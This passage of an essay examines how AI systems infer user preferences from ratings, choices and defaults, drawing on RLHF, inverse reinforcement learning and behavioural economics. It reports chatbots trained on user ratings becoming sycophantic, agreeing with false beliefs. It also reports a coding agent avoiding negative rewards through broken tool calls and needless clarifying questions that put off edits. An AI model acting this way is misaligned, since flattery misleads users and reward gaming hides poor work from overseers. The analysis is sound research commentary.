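The simulated users are the weak point of the study, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harmful replies. The models were also small by today's standards. We can't infer from the experiments how often real chatbots treat susceptible people differently, but they show that rewarding models for high user ratings can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

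### How training amplifies a small preference for agreement

Flattery can also spread to ordinary users who only slightly prefer it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens when a user states a false belief and the chatbot can either agree or correct her. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees earns g more reward than every reply that corrects. Then

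odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(t × g)

where t measures how strongly the training pursues the reward. Suppose the chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and g = 0.5. With t = 1, it will agree 29% of the time afterwards. With t = 4 the figure is 65%, and with t = 10 it is 97%. The preference in the data is the same each time, but harder training turns a slight tilt into near-certainty. If g is negative, the same process makes the chatbot correct people more often.

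Real replies vary in their scores, which complicates the prediction. Replies that correct the user may score higher on average, but strong training can still shift the chatbot towards agreement if a few agreeing replies score extremely high.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from larger sets made agreement with the user's mistake more common on these questions and rarer on the others. Optimising the reward would therefore make the chatbot more truthful on most of the questions but more likely to agree with the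 user's mistake on the rest.

The researchers suspect that the bias is worst when people rate replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they press thumbs-up, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer a reply that shares it. They haven't tested this.

Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much the replies in three datasets of human judgements validated what the user had said. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, the preferred reply was more validating than the other in 28.4% of pairs, less validating in 19.8%, and tied with it in the rest. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for validation was often strongest where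 the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters preferred the more validating reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but preferred the less validating one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. These ratings may therefore depend more on who the raters are and what role they have than on any general human taste for flattery.

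A weak average preference is only partly reassuring, because the formula shows that intensive training can greatly amplify its effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model might learn to agree from cases where the user was right, then agree when the user is wrong. But ratings aren't the only cause of flattery. When the researchers put a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

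### What these signals are good for

Companies have good reasons to keep collecting these signals. Real users bring enormous numbers of problems that no test designer would think of. Cursor's model for code suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Complaints are especially useful. Even in its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the launch, before it decided to withdraw the update.

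A company can learn from a thumbs-down without using it as a reward in training. If many users suddenly reject the developer's kind of question, engineers can read a sample of the replies to find the fault. Someone still has to interpret the ratings, but the chatbot can't learn to avoid low ones.

Coding tools also make it possible to check a user's first reaction against later events. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. Kept characters are better evidence of value than acceptance alone, because the code survived at least some of the programmer's editing.

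The results for code suggestions are also encouraging. Jackson and colleagues report that, after training on what users accepted and rejected, Cursor's model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore. Flattery or habit seems unlikely to have produced this result.

In March 2026, Cursor reported that it takes about five hours to turn users' reactions into an improved model for its agent Composer. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest and were reported by the company that sells the product, but they concern outcomes programmers care about.

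According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary clarifying questions to put off edits. These questions postponed edits that the user might reject. Meta's thumbs-up model was instead biased against clarifying questions, which rarely earned a thumbs-up in Meta's chats. An agent that puts off difficult edits can get fewer complaints and have a larger share of its edits survive, so Cursor's two figures would be more convincing alongside a count of the tasks that users finished.

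## Would more data on behaviour solve the problem?

What people do depends on both what they want and how they decide, and a record of their behaviour doesn't separate the two. A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't solve this problem, even for a company like Cursor, with hundreds of millions of requests a day. On some questions, people may also have no settled preference for the data to reveal.

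### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose a user keeps every default, leaving data sharing on or off as she finds it. A learner has enough data on her past choices to predict her perfectly. Every row of this table still explains her choices equally well.

| What she wants | How she decides | What an assistant should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| To share | Never changes a setting | Turn sharing on |
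| Not to share | Never changes a setting | Turn sharing off |
| Nothing in particular | Never changes a setting | Either |
| Whatever the default is | Picks what she wants | Keep the default |
| The opposite of the default | Picks what she doesn't want | Reverse the default |

The learner's data already include her choices under both defaults, which Goldin and Reck's method requires for a group. Another thousand observations would fit all five rows as well as the existing ones do.

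Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. Even complete knowledge of the behaviour p(R) isn't enough to work out R, because any R fits that behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces it, as "never changes a setting" does in the table. A learner that makes no assumptions about the planner can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does for the person.

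Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Such a program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last three rows of the table come close to this minimum because they add almost nothing to a description of what she does.

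A realistic explanation would be longer. It might have to include her mild dislike of sharing, the nuisance of changing a setting, and her habit of putting off chores when she is busy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account would include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They use examples to support the claim that realistic explanations are longer, but don't prove it. The comparison also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.

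We also can't use simplicity to distinguish an explanation from its reverse. A person who mostly succeeds in getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and mostly fails, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Nobody would describe an ordinary person in the second way. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Their term for these is "normative assumptions". Goldin and Reck make one when they assume that consistent choosers get what they prefer. This assumption is modest, but no amount of data could have supplied it. The learner can't simply ask people for these assumptions either, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

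### Watching people in a new situation

The problem is easier if the learner can assume that people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer what people want from sequences of choices. Even for a rational person, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A learner can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability.

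Suppose a developer reads her agent's code changes 90% of the time. If the learner sets the reward for each action to the log of its probability, reading gets ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and skipping gets ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The learner would infer that she enjoys reading code changes, although she may read them only because bugs take time to fix later. If she then got an agent that never makes mistakes, she would keep reading if she enjoys it and stop if she only wanted to avoid bugs.

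Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine what she wants, up to a constant. This is a good reason to collect varied data instead of more of the same. But the proof assumes that she chooses well in both environments and understands how they differ. If she keeps reading the flawless agent's code, she may enjoy it, may not have noticed the improvement, or may be reading out of habit. Once the learner allows for these possibilities, it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

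### A bias that looks like a different world

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who are still finding out what works for them. It uses a bandit model, in which a user repeatedly chooses among options with fixed but unknown success rates. For example, a developer might choose among four coding assistants, each of which can solve some share of her tasks. After every attempt, she updates her beliefs about the assistant she used. She then draws a plausible success rate for each assistant from her current beliefs and picks the one with the highest draw. She therefore experiments while she is unsure, and does so less as evidence builds up. The observer sees only which assistant she picks.

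Suppose she misjudges results at a fixed rate. She recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An assistant with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

In one of the paper's simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. Options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to the user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options succeed at the rates the biased user perceives. This holds however long the record is, so anyone who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling the two users apart. Classifiers that the researchers trained on thousands of simulated histories were right about 50% of the time.

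How much this matters depends on the bias. In this example, the gap between any two options shrinks to 60% of its true size (u − v), but their order stays the same. The user still tends to settle on the best option, and the learner only underestimates how much better it is. In another simulation, u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, so the user mostly sees successes as failures and failures as successes. An assistant that works 60% of the time then seems to work 50% of the time, while one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70%, so the user will tend to settle on the worse one. Someone who judges answers by how much they agree with her could have this kind of bias.

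The theorem applies only when the observer can't see the true outcomes. In the simulations, an observer that saw which attempts had actually succeeded could learn which user was biased. Developers of coding tools can sometimes get this information by running tests on the code. True success is much harder to define for a companion chatbot.

### Making an option fail on purpose

Other biases depend on what a person already believes. Under confirmation bias, the more she trusts an assistant, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes, which increases her trust further. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get permanently stuck with an inferior option. In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, the user got stuck with an option that succeeded half the time, although a better one was available.

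An observer can expose this bias by making the trusted option fail. Suppose a user starts as if she had counted five successes and one failure, so she expects the option to succeed 83% of the time (5/6). It then fails 16 times in a row. An unbiased user has now counted 17 failures and expects a success rate of 23% (5/22). In the researchers' simulation, she expected 33% and 38% from the alternatives, so she would usually switch. A user who saw all 16 failures as successes would expect 95% (21/22) and stay.

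After 16 forced failures, the two kinds of simulated user chose so differently that an observer could tell them apart with about 5% error if both kinds were equally common. When users were free to leave the failing option, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had only about ten failures on average.

| Kind of bias | Can watching choices reveal it? | Can forced failures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
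| Fixed | No | Not if the user never mistakes a failure for a success |
| Grows with the user's confidence | Unknown | Yes, under the model's assumptions |

A fixed bias can stay hidden because biased and unbiased users both see a forced failure as a failure and react in the same way. If the user sometimes mistakes failures for successes, forced failures affect the two differently, but Biechy and colleagues haven't worked out how well an observer could then tell them apart. The proofs also leave open whether detecting confirmation bias requires forcing failures, or whether watching the user might be enough.

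The test assumes that the observer knows how much experience a user's confidence is based on. A user who has counted 500 successes and 100 failures also expects an 83% success rate. After 16 more failures she expects 81% and sensibly stays, but an observer who didn't know about her earlier experience would mistake her for a biased user.

Real people would also react to 16 failures in ways the model leaves out. They might quit in annoyance or stop trusting the whole product. Biechy and colleagues call even this many failures far too disruptive for real use and argue that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They suggest testing the method on consenting users, with low stakes and counter-evidence that users can check. They have not yet tried it on human users.

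### Learning how people go wrong

A learner could also try to work out people's biases from their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early, and still misses the deadline despite working through the night. A learner that doesn't know people underestimate how long work takes might infer that she enjoys working at night.

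Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they also gave the learner either examples labelled with what the person wanted or a starting assumption that people plan almost perfectly. They tested the method on simulated people moving around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some of them were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and some also made random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward a planner could collect by relying on what the learner inferred people wanted.

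| How the learner treats people's decisions | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes they are perfect | 67% |
| Assumes they are good apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learns how they decide, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learns how they decide, from examples with known wants | 90% |
| Learns how they decide, with neither kind of help | 3% |

The learner without help still predicted behaviour well. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started from near-perfect planning. But acting on the wants it inferred for these people earned 3% of the available reward, compared with 89% for the other learner. A company that chose between the two by how well they predicted users' next clicks would pick the learner without help, even though it had learned almost nothing about what users want.

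A learner also does worse when it has to learn how people decide than when it starts with the correct model. For people who planned perfectly, a learner that assumed perfect planning recovered 98% of the reward, about 11 points more than when it learned their planning from data. But with the same assumption, it recovered only 9% for otherwise identical people who made random errors.

These simulations were simple, and Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that people have the same bias across tasks. For example, someone who approves permission prompts without looking may read contracts carefully. *More Than Irrational* (2025) addresses a narrower problem, inferring how imperfect memory affects a person's choices. Its method assumes that both the learner and the person know how their environment works, and its model of memory is probably too simple for real people.

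Real feedback also mixes biased and unbiased answers to the same question. Horter and colleagues object that many earlier methods apply one correction to a whole situation. If most people make a mistake on a question, the learner gives less weight to every answer to it, including those from people who avoided the mistake.

### When a bias helps

If a learner knows how someone is biased, the bias can make her behaviour more informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care much about speed, and otherwise tries to overtake. The learner could infer almost nothing from the far-sighted driver's behaviour about which of four possible sets of preferences she had, but it got about half the information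 it needed from watching the short-sighted driver.

The effort of changing a setting can help reveal preferences in the same way, because a developer who turns sharing off must dislike it enough to make that effort. But a bias can help only if behaviour still varies with what the person wants. The user who keeps every default would do so whatever she wanted, so even a perfect model of her decisions would reveal nothing about her preferences.

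When Chan and colleagues' learner treated a systematic bias as random error, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Modelling the type of bias correctly was often enough, even if its strength was wrong.

This is encouraging, because a learner may not need a complete theory of human error. But Chan and colleagues could measure success only because they had set the simulated people's preferences themselves. With real people, researchers would have to infer the true preferences from behaviour or from what people say, and both may be biased. Real people may also lack a definite preference, which the simulated people always had.

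### Preferences made in the asking

Many psychologists and economists think that people often construct a preference when they are asked to choose, instead of looking one up. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment on coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and then said what prices they would accept to sell it back. Others chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers.

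A larger experiment would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which one is the mug's real value to a student. Averaging them wouldn't help, because the average depends on how many students the researchers assign to each group. The gift card experiment has the same problem with privacy. Most shoppers kept whichever card they received first, so many may have had no settled price for anonymity.

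The time of day can have a similar effect. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for the following week. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy when choosing in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than when choosing just after lunch. A learner could predict both choices very well without being able to determine which snack to order.

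As De Peuter and colleagues argued about choices among trips, such shifts don't prove that people have no stable preferences. But a learner that assumes a single value always exists will output one even if there isn't one.

### The dispute over purified preferences

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's influential version, a decision is bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Horter and colleagues' corrections for bias have a similar aim.

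Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent supposedly has consistent preferences, but nobody explains where they come from. Better reasoning can show a student that two valuations of the same mug conflict, but it can't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. It also can't show whether an apple is a more rational choice than a Mars bar.

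Some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell an identical product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is safe to assume that these customers want to pay less, so the final price ranks the tariffs without relying on anyone's judgement. There is no such ranking for mugs or snacks.

Infante and colleagues also see a tension in Sunstein and Thaler's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. Sunstein and Thaler say these customers have no well-formed preferences, so the director should arrange the food in the way she thinks will make them best off. But they also say their proposals should make people better off by their own judgement. If customers have no firm preferences before they see the counter, it is hard to say what that judgement would be. Infante and colleagues add that describing choices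 as mistakes makes steering people seem less paternalistic. That description would be useful to a company that wants to steer its users into sharing data.

The cautious rule described earlier, which B. Douglas Bernheim developed with Rangel, avoids the inner agent because it relies only on what people choose. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) expects people's behaviour to be coherent enough for such a rule to be useful. Suppose one student had both of the median valuations from the mug experiment. However the question was put, she would take the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so the rule settles those comparisons. Her choices conflict between $3.12 and $7.12, so the rule leaves the mug's value uncertain across a range more than half the size of the higher valuation.

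*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying someone's preferences means making them coherent, which doesn't require a perfect reasoner hidden inside her. This is a good answer to the psychological objection, but it doesn't tell a learner which coherent preferences to choose. Giving the mug the same value in both situations would be coherent whether that value was $3.12 or $7.12.

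The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Sugden has since argued for judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative has limitations too. An assistant would find Sugden's approach hard to apply in some cases, because a request for the developer's data may need an immediate answer, and the assistant can't both grant and refuse it.

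The developer's sharing decision raises both kinds of question. Her belief that her private repositories are exempt is a mistake, like choosing the wrong energy tariff. The assistant can correct it using GitHub's terms, without any theory of an inner agent. How much privacy she would give up for better code suggestions is more like the value of the mug. If she would turn down $7 to give up her privacy but wouldn't pay $3 to get it back, more records of her behaviour won't reveal a single price.

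## When should a learner ask, and how should it weigh what it observes?

If the developer's behaviour doesn't make clear what she wants, her assistant could ask her, since she knows things about herself that no log contains. But a question demands more of the attention that banners and permission prompts have already worn down, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. In two experiments from 2026, people's choices were a better guide than what they said they wanted.

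### Describing a preference or showing it

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and the agent's choices could decide how much money they won. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a person's 13 choices, and another saw only the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs.

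Across 267 people, the copy that saw choices was right 74% of the time and the copy that read instructions 71%. With no information about the person, Claude was right 65% of the time, because some lotteries appeal to nearly everyone. Two difficult past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, raised accuracy only to 68%, because people with different tastes make the same easy choices and these therefore reveal little about an individual's tastes.

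The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to write them. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, a copy that read only the description was right 73% of the time. This suggests that most of the preference could be put into words, though people often failed to do so themselves. Instructions still worked better than choices for 28% of participants, but most people couldn't tell which method worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked which method the agent should use, 56% of those for whom one did better picked that one, which is not clearly different from chance.

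In this experiment, predictions based on a person's choices differed from those based on her instructions about a quarter of the time. When given both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. The choice of model can therefore determine which evidence an assistant follows.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between people's choices and the reasons they gave. Fifty people who handle email at work compared pairs of invented emails and chose which one they would rather have AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine. Effort was the best predictor of people's choices, and urgency had no predictive value on average. Yet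 when people ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices. Giving all four factors equal weight did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights taken from behaviour reached 61.3%. These differences are small, and the behavioural weights seem to have been tested on the same choices they came from, which gave them an advantage. The rankings were also close, with urgency averaging 2.06 and effort 2.18. Urgency may have had opposite effects on routine and new requests. People seemed to want more help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, though that pattern could be chance. Still, a settings page where these people stated when they wanted help would probably have put too much weight on urgency.

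The two studies by Lai and colleagues don't support their conclusion that writing assistants should learn from use, such as which suggestions people accept, instead of asking people to configure them. Neither study had a default, so nobody could answer by doing nothing. Participants chose between two options with no other task to attend to, and in the lottery study they had money at stake. These choices are much more like the ones Christiano and colleagues' contractors made between paired video clips than like a sharing setting that the developer has never opened.

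Both studies also scored each method by how well it predicted further choices of the same kind, which is fair when people choose carefully. If Ellis and Huang had preselected one lottery in every pair, a person's record of keeping the preselected lottery would have predicted her next choice very well, but her written instructions might have been the only evidence of what she liked. The researchers say that agents are harder to judge when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of present bias.

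Some wants never show up in choices. A person may click on celebrity gossip every evening and wish she didn't. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a recommender can't infer such wishes from behaviour, and that one designed to respect them could hardly avoid asking people explicitly.

So the assistant should ask, but usually about a specific case rather than a general rule. People are bad at answering questions like "How much do you value privacy?" The developer has to make a choice if the assistant instead asks, "This service wants to read your client's repository to improve its suggestions. Should I allow it?" The assistant could learn more from two or three questions like this, chosen because people answer them differently, than from a page of preferences. To learn what she would like to change in her own habits, though, it has to ask her directly.

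### Requiring everyone to choose

A company can also ask everyone by requiring an active choice. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied the employer mentioned earlier, where this sped up pension enrolment. Staff hired in early 1997 had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join, while those hired a year later had to phone to join.

The firm did not penalize staff for ignoring the form, and it quietly treated silence as a refusal. Only about 5% of staff failed to return it. Carroll and colleagues attribute the high return rate to the other papers in the packet, some of them legally required, and to reminders from the personnel department. A software company could copy this by asking about data sharing among the steps a user must complete to set up an account.

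Carroll and colleagues compared the savings rates that staff chose under a deadline with the rates that similar staff had reached after 30 months without one. The averages were about the same. If the deadline had made people careless, their rates should have looked more random, but the part of the variation that age, pay, sex and marital status couldn't explain was slightly smaller under the deadline. This fits careful choices, though it could also mean that people in a hurry paid less attention to their own circumstances. The firm changed other things when it dropped the form, including moving from paper to telephone, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the deadline's effect.

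An active choice takes everybody's time, even when the default would have suited them. It may come at a bad moment or demand a decision that the person isn't equipped to make. Carroll and colleagues weigh these drawbacks against the harm from procrastination in a model where the effort of deciding varies from day to day. With a default, a person can wait for a day when deciding is easy, but someone with strong present bias may wait far too long. In this model, an active choice is best when people procrastinate and want different things, while a default in the middle of the range is best when they want much the same thing and don't procrastinate much.

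When people procrastinate only a little but want very different things, the best default can be one towards one end of the range, even though it suits few of them. People who want something very different have a strong reason to switch at once, while those who want something close to it can take their time. Such a default would also help a preference learner, because more people would reveal what they want by switching.

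Whether to ask should also depend on what the person knows. Carroll and colleagues think employees know better than their employer how much they can afford to save, but often know less about how to invest it. They therefore suggest requiring employees to choose a savings rate but giving them a default investment fund. An assistant could likewise ask the developer whether her client would object to an outside company reading the code, because she can answer that. It could use a default for the connection's encryption setting, because she probably has no view on it and forcing her to choose would produce noise.

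### When nobody knows why people keep the default

Whether to require a choice depends on why people would otherwise do nothing, which is often unclear. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how strong this dependence is. In its model, a person leaves the default only if she would gain more than an apparent cost γ, which works like the switching cost described earlier. Only a share π of it is real, in the sense that leaving would make her worse off by π × γ. If she is rationally avoiding paperwork, π is 1. If she never noticed the setting, π is 0. If she procrastinates and foresees it, π equals her present-bias factor β, so a β of 0.7 makes 70% of the apparent cost real.

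Suppose the developer would gain $100 from her best setting but behaves as if changing it would cost $250, so she stays with the default. She would behave the same way whether all of that cost is real or only 4% of it is. Making her choose leaves her $90 better off if 4% is real, because the real cost is then $10, but $150 worse off if all of it is real.

Goldin and Reck prove that this uncertainty can't be avoided when people want different things. If π is low enough for everyone, forcing a choice is the best policy available. If π is high enough, forcing a choice is worse than any default, because everyone who would have stayed with the default was right to do so. Observed choices can reveal what people want and the size of γ, but not π.

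In data from a pension plan, the employer should have made everyone choose if the real cost of deciding was below 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. If it was higher, the best default was the contribution rate that the fewest people would opt out of, which at this firm was the rate that earned the largest employer contribution. These results assume that people who choose actively choose well. If employees who pick their own rate tend to save too little, the case for making them choose weakens, and a fairly high default looks better.

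A learner can't settle this by calculation, but it can often make a good guess at the real cost. A plain yes-or-no question about data sharing takes a few seconds to read and perhaps a minute to think about. Unless the developer would find the decision distressing, most of a $250 reluctance to open the settings page is probably not a real cost. Writing a detailed policy for everything an agent may do could take an afternoon, so a sensible default may serve her better in that case. If a company doesn't know which of its users' choices to trust, it can reduce the cost of asking by writing a shorter question.

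### Varying the default and keeping a record of it

Companies won't always be able to ask, so they also need to learn more from the behaviour they observe. The most direct way is to randomise the default, since the two-default formula requires people's choices under each default, and this doesn't take many people. Suppose millions of users have sharing on by default and 65% keep it on. If the company gives a random 1,000 new users the opposite default and 40% of them turn sharing on, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points.

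Some of those 1,000 users will end up with a setting they wouldn't have wanted. Where the law requires opt-in consent, a company also can't switch sharing on for a random half of its users to see who objects. It could instead compare opt-in with an active choice, which shows how many people say yes when they have to answer.

When a choice recurs, a designer can randomise how the options are presented to a single person. A coding agent could vary which button it highlights when it asks the developer about harmless actions, such as where to save a temporary file. If her answers follow the highlight, she probably isn't reading, and the agent should learn little from her other quick answers that day. Varying the highlight would be reckless for dangerous actions, because some people would press whichever button was highlighted.

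Even a company that never experiments can record the conditions of each choice, including the default, the wording, the number of clicks each answer took, how many prompts the person had already seen that day, and whether she opened any details. Suppose half of a company's users chose under opt-in, with 40% sharing, and half under opt-out, with 65% sharing. If nobody recorded which users had which default, the company would know only that 52.5% shared. The data would look the same if 52.5% firmly wanted to share and the default had no effect on anyone.

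Such records are easy to keep and don't interrupt anyone, but they are sensitive because a company can use them to learn which users choose whichever button is highlighted, and so whom it can steer. That is a good reason to store the conditions of each choice with the choice itself, and to avoid building a lasting score of how suggestible each person is.

### Giving each observation its weight

With such records, the learner can weigh each choice by how much more likely someone who wants the option is to make it than someone who doesn't. Suppose sharing is on by default, and 95% of people who want to share leave it on, while 70% of those who don't want to share also leave it on. If a developer leaves it on, the odds that she wants to share are multiplied by 95/70, or about 1.4. If she turns it off, the odds that she doesn't want to share are multiplied by 30/5, or 6. One person turning sharing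 off therefore counts for nearly as much as six people leaving it on, much as refusing an agent's action counts for more than approving one.

The weights should come from evidence about the particular interface. Effort alone isn't enough, since a person can work hard to reach a setting she has misunderstood. But the pension data suggest that effort reflects strength of feeling. Carroll and colleagues found that, among employees who had to phone to join, those who wanted to save more, and so were further from the default of zero, tended to call sooner. They found the same pattern at a firm with automatic enrolment. A developer who turns sharing off on the day of the announcement therefore probably minds it more than one who does so in the autumn.

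*Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* offers a modest hint of the same thing. In the experiment, pupils could sign up for a scheme meant to help them control their behaviour, and making it opt-out raised sign-ups by 17 percentage points. Teachers weren't very good at predicting who would sign up, but they did better when pupils had to opt in. One explanation is that an opt-in choice reflects things about a pupil that a teacher can see, and that enrolling pupils by default obscures those differences.

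Giving more weight to effortful choices is risky because some people find the effort easier. At the pension firm, older, married and better-paid employees enrolled sooner. Technically confident users are probably the quickest to find a privacy setting, so a learner that counts only the people who change settings would mostly learn what confident users want. It can use the weights to set its confidence in each person's preferences, but to estimate what everybody prefers, it still needs to ask some of the people who did nothing.

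Repeated choices call for a discount. Statisticians have a standard formula for observations that resemble one another. If n choices have an average correlation of r, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent choices. A hundred approvals with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two, and no number of further approvals would ever be worth more than two. The discount makes the learner slower to notice a preference that really is stable. It can recover some of that speed by giving more credit to choices the person made on different days, through different screens or for different tasks. The formula also corrects only for false confidence. If the button's colour pushed all hundred approvals the same way, the learner will be less sure of the wrong answer, but it will still have the wrong answer.

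Asking again after people have tried something addresses a different weakness, which is that they can't have an informed view of it beforehand. In the search engine experiment, an offer to try Bing changed far more people's choices than asking them to choose did. An assistant could ask about a new feature once at the start and again after, say, 20 uses. The second question takes attention, and a company should ask it of those who said yes as well as those who refused, with the same wording and number of clicks, so that it doesn't just wear down those who refused.

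### A cheap way to object

People can also help a learner that lets them correct it. On most feeds, people can object to a recommendation only by ignoring it, which is hard when the recommendation is tempting. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much easier objecting becomes when people can send a small extra signal.

The model builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves. Here the reflective self decides whether to open a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The system tries to maximize viewing time, and it can recommend either tempting videos, which everyone watches for longer, or useful ones. Many other users really prefer the tempting videos, so the system starts with those.

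Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to our user and holds her for 20 minutes on average, while a useful one is worth 10 and holds her for ten minutes. If she refuses the tempting video, the system learns what kind of user she is and switches. She gives up 8 now to gain an extra 2 from every later recommendation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on her horizon, meaning roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. She needs a horizon longer than

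value of useful / (value of useful − value of tempting) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If she looks less far ahead, she keeps watching tempting videos and the system never finds out that she would rather have the others.

Now suppose the system adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it costs her 0.5 in effort. She no longer has to refuse every tempting video to make her point. She can press the button and still watch just under half of them, because at that rate a tempting video brings the system slightly less than the ten minutes it would get from a useful one. Let s be the average time a useful video holds her divided by the average time a tempting one does, here 10/20. The horizon she needs becomes

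(value of useful − s × value of tempting + cost of the signal) / (value of useful − value of tempting) = (10 − 4 + 0.5) / 2 = 3.25

A user who looks four recommendations ahead would therefore steer the system if it had the button and give in to it otherwise. The less effort the button takes, the greater the benefit. If pressing it took no effort, users would only need to look three recommendations ahead to steer.

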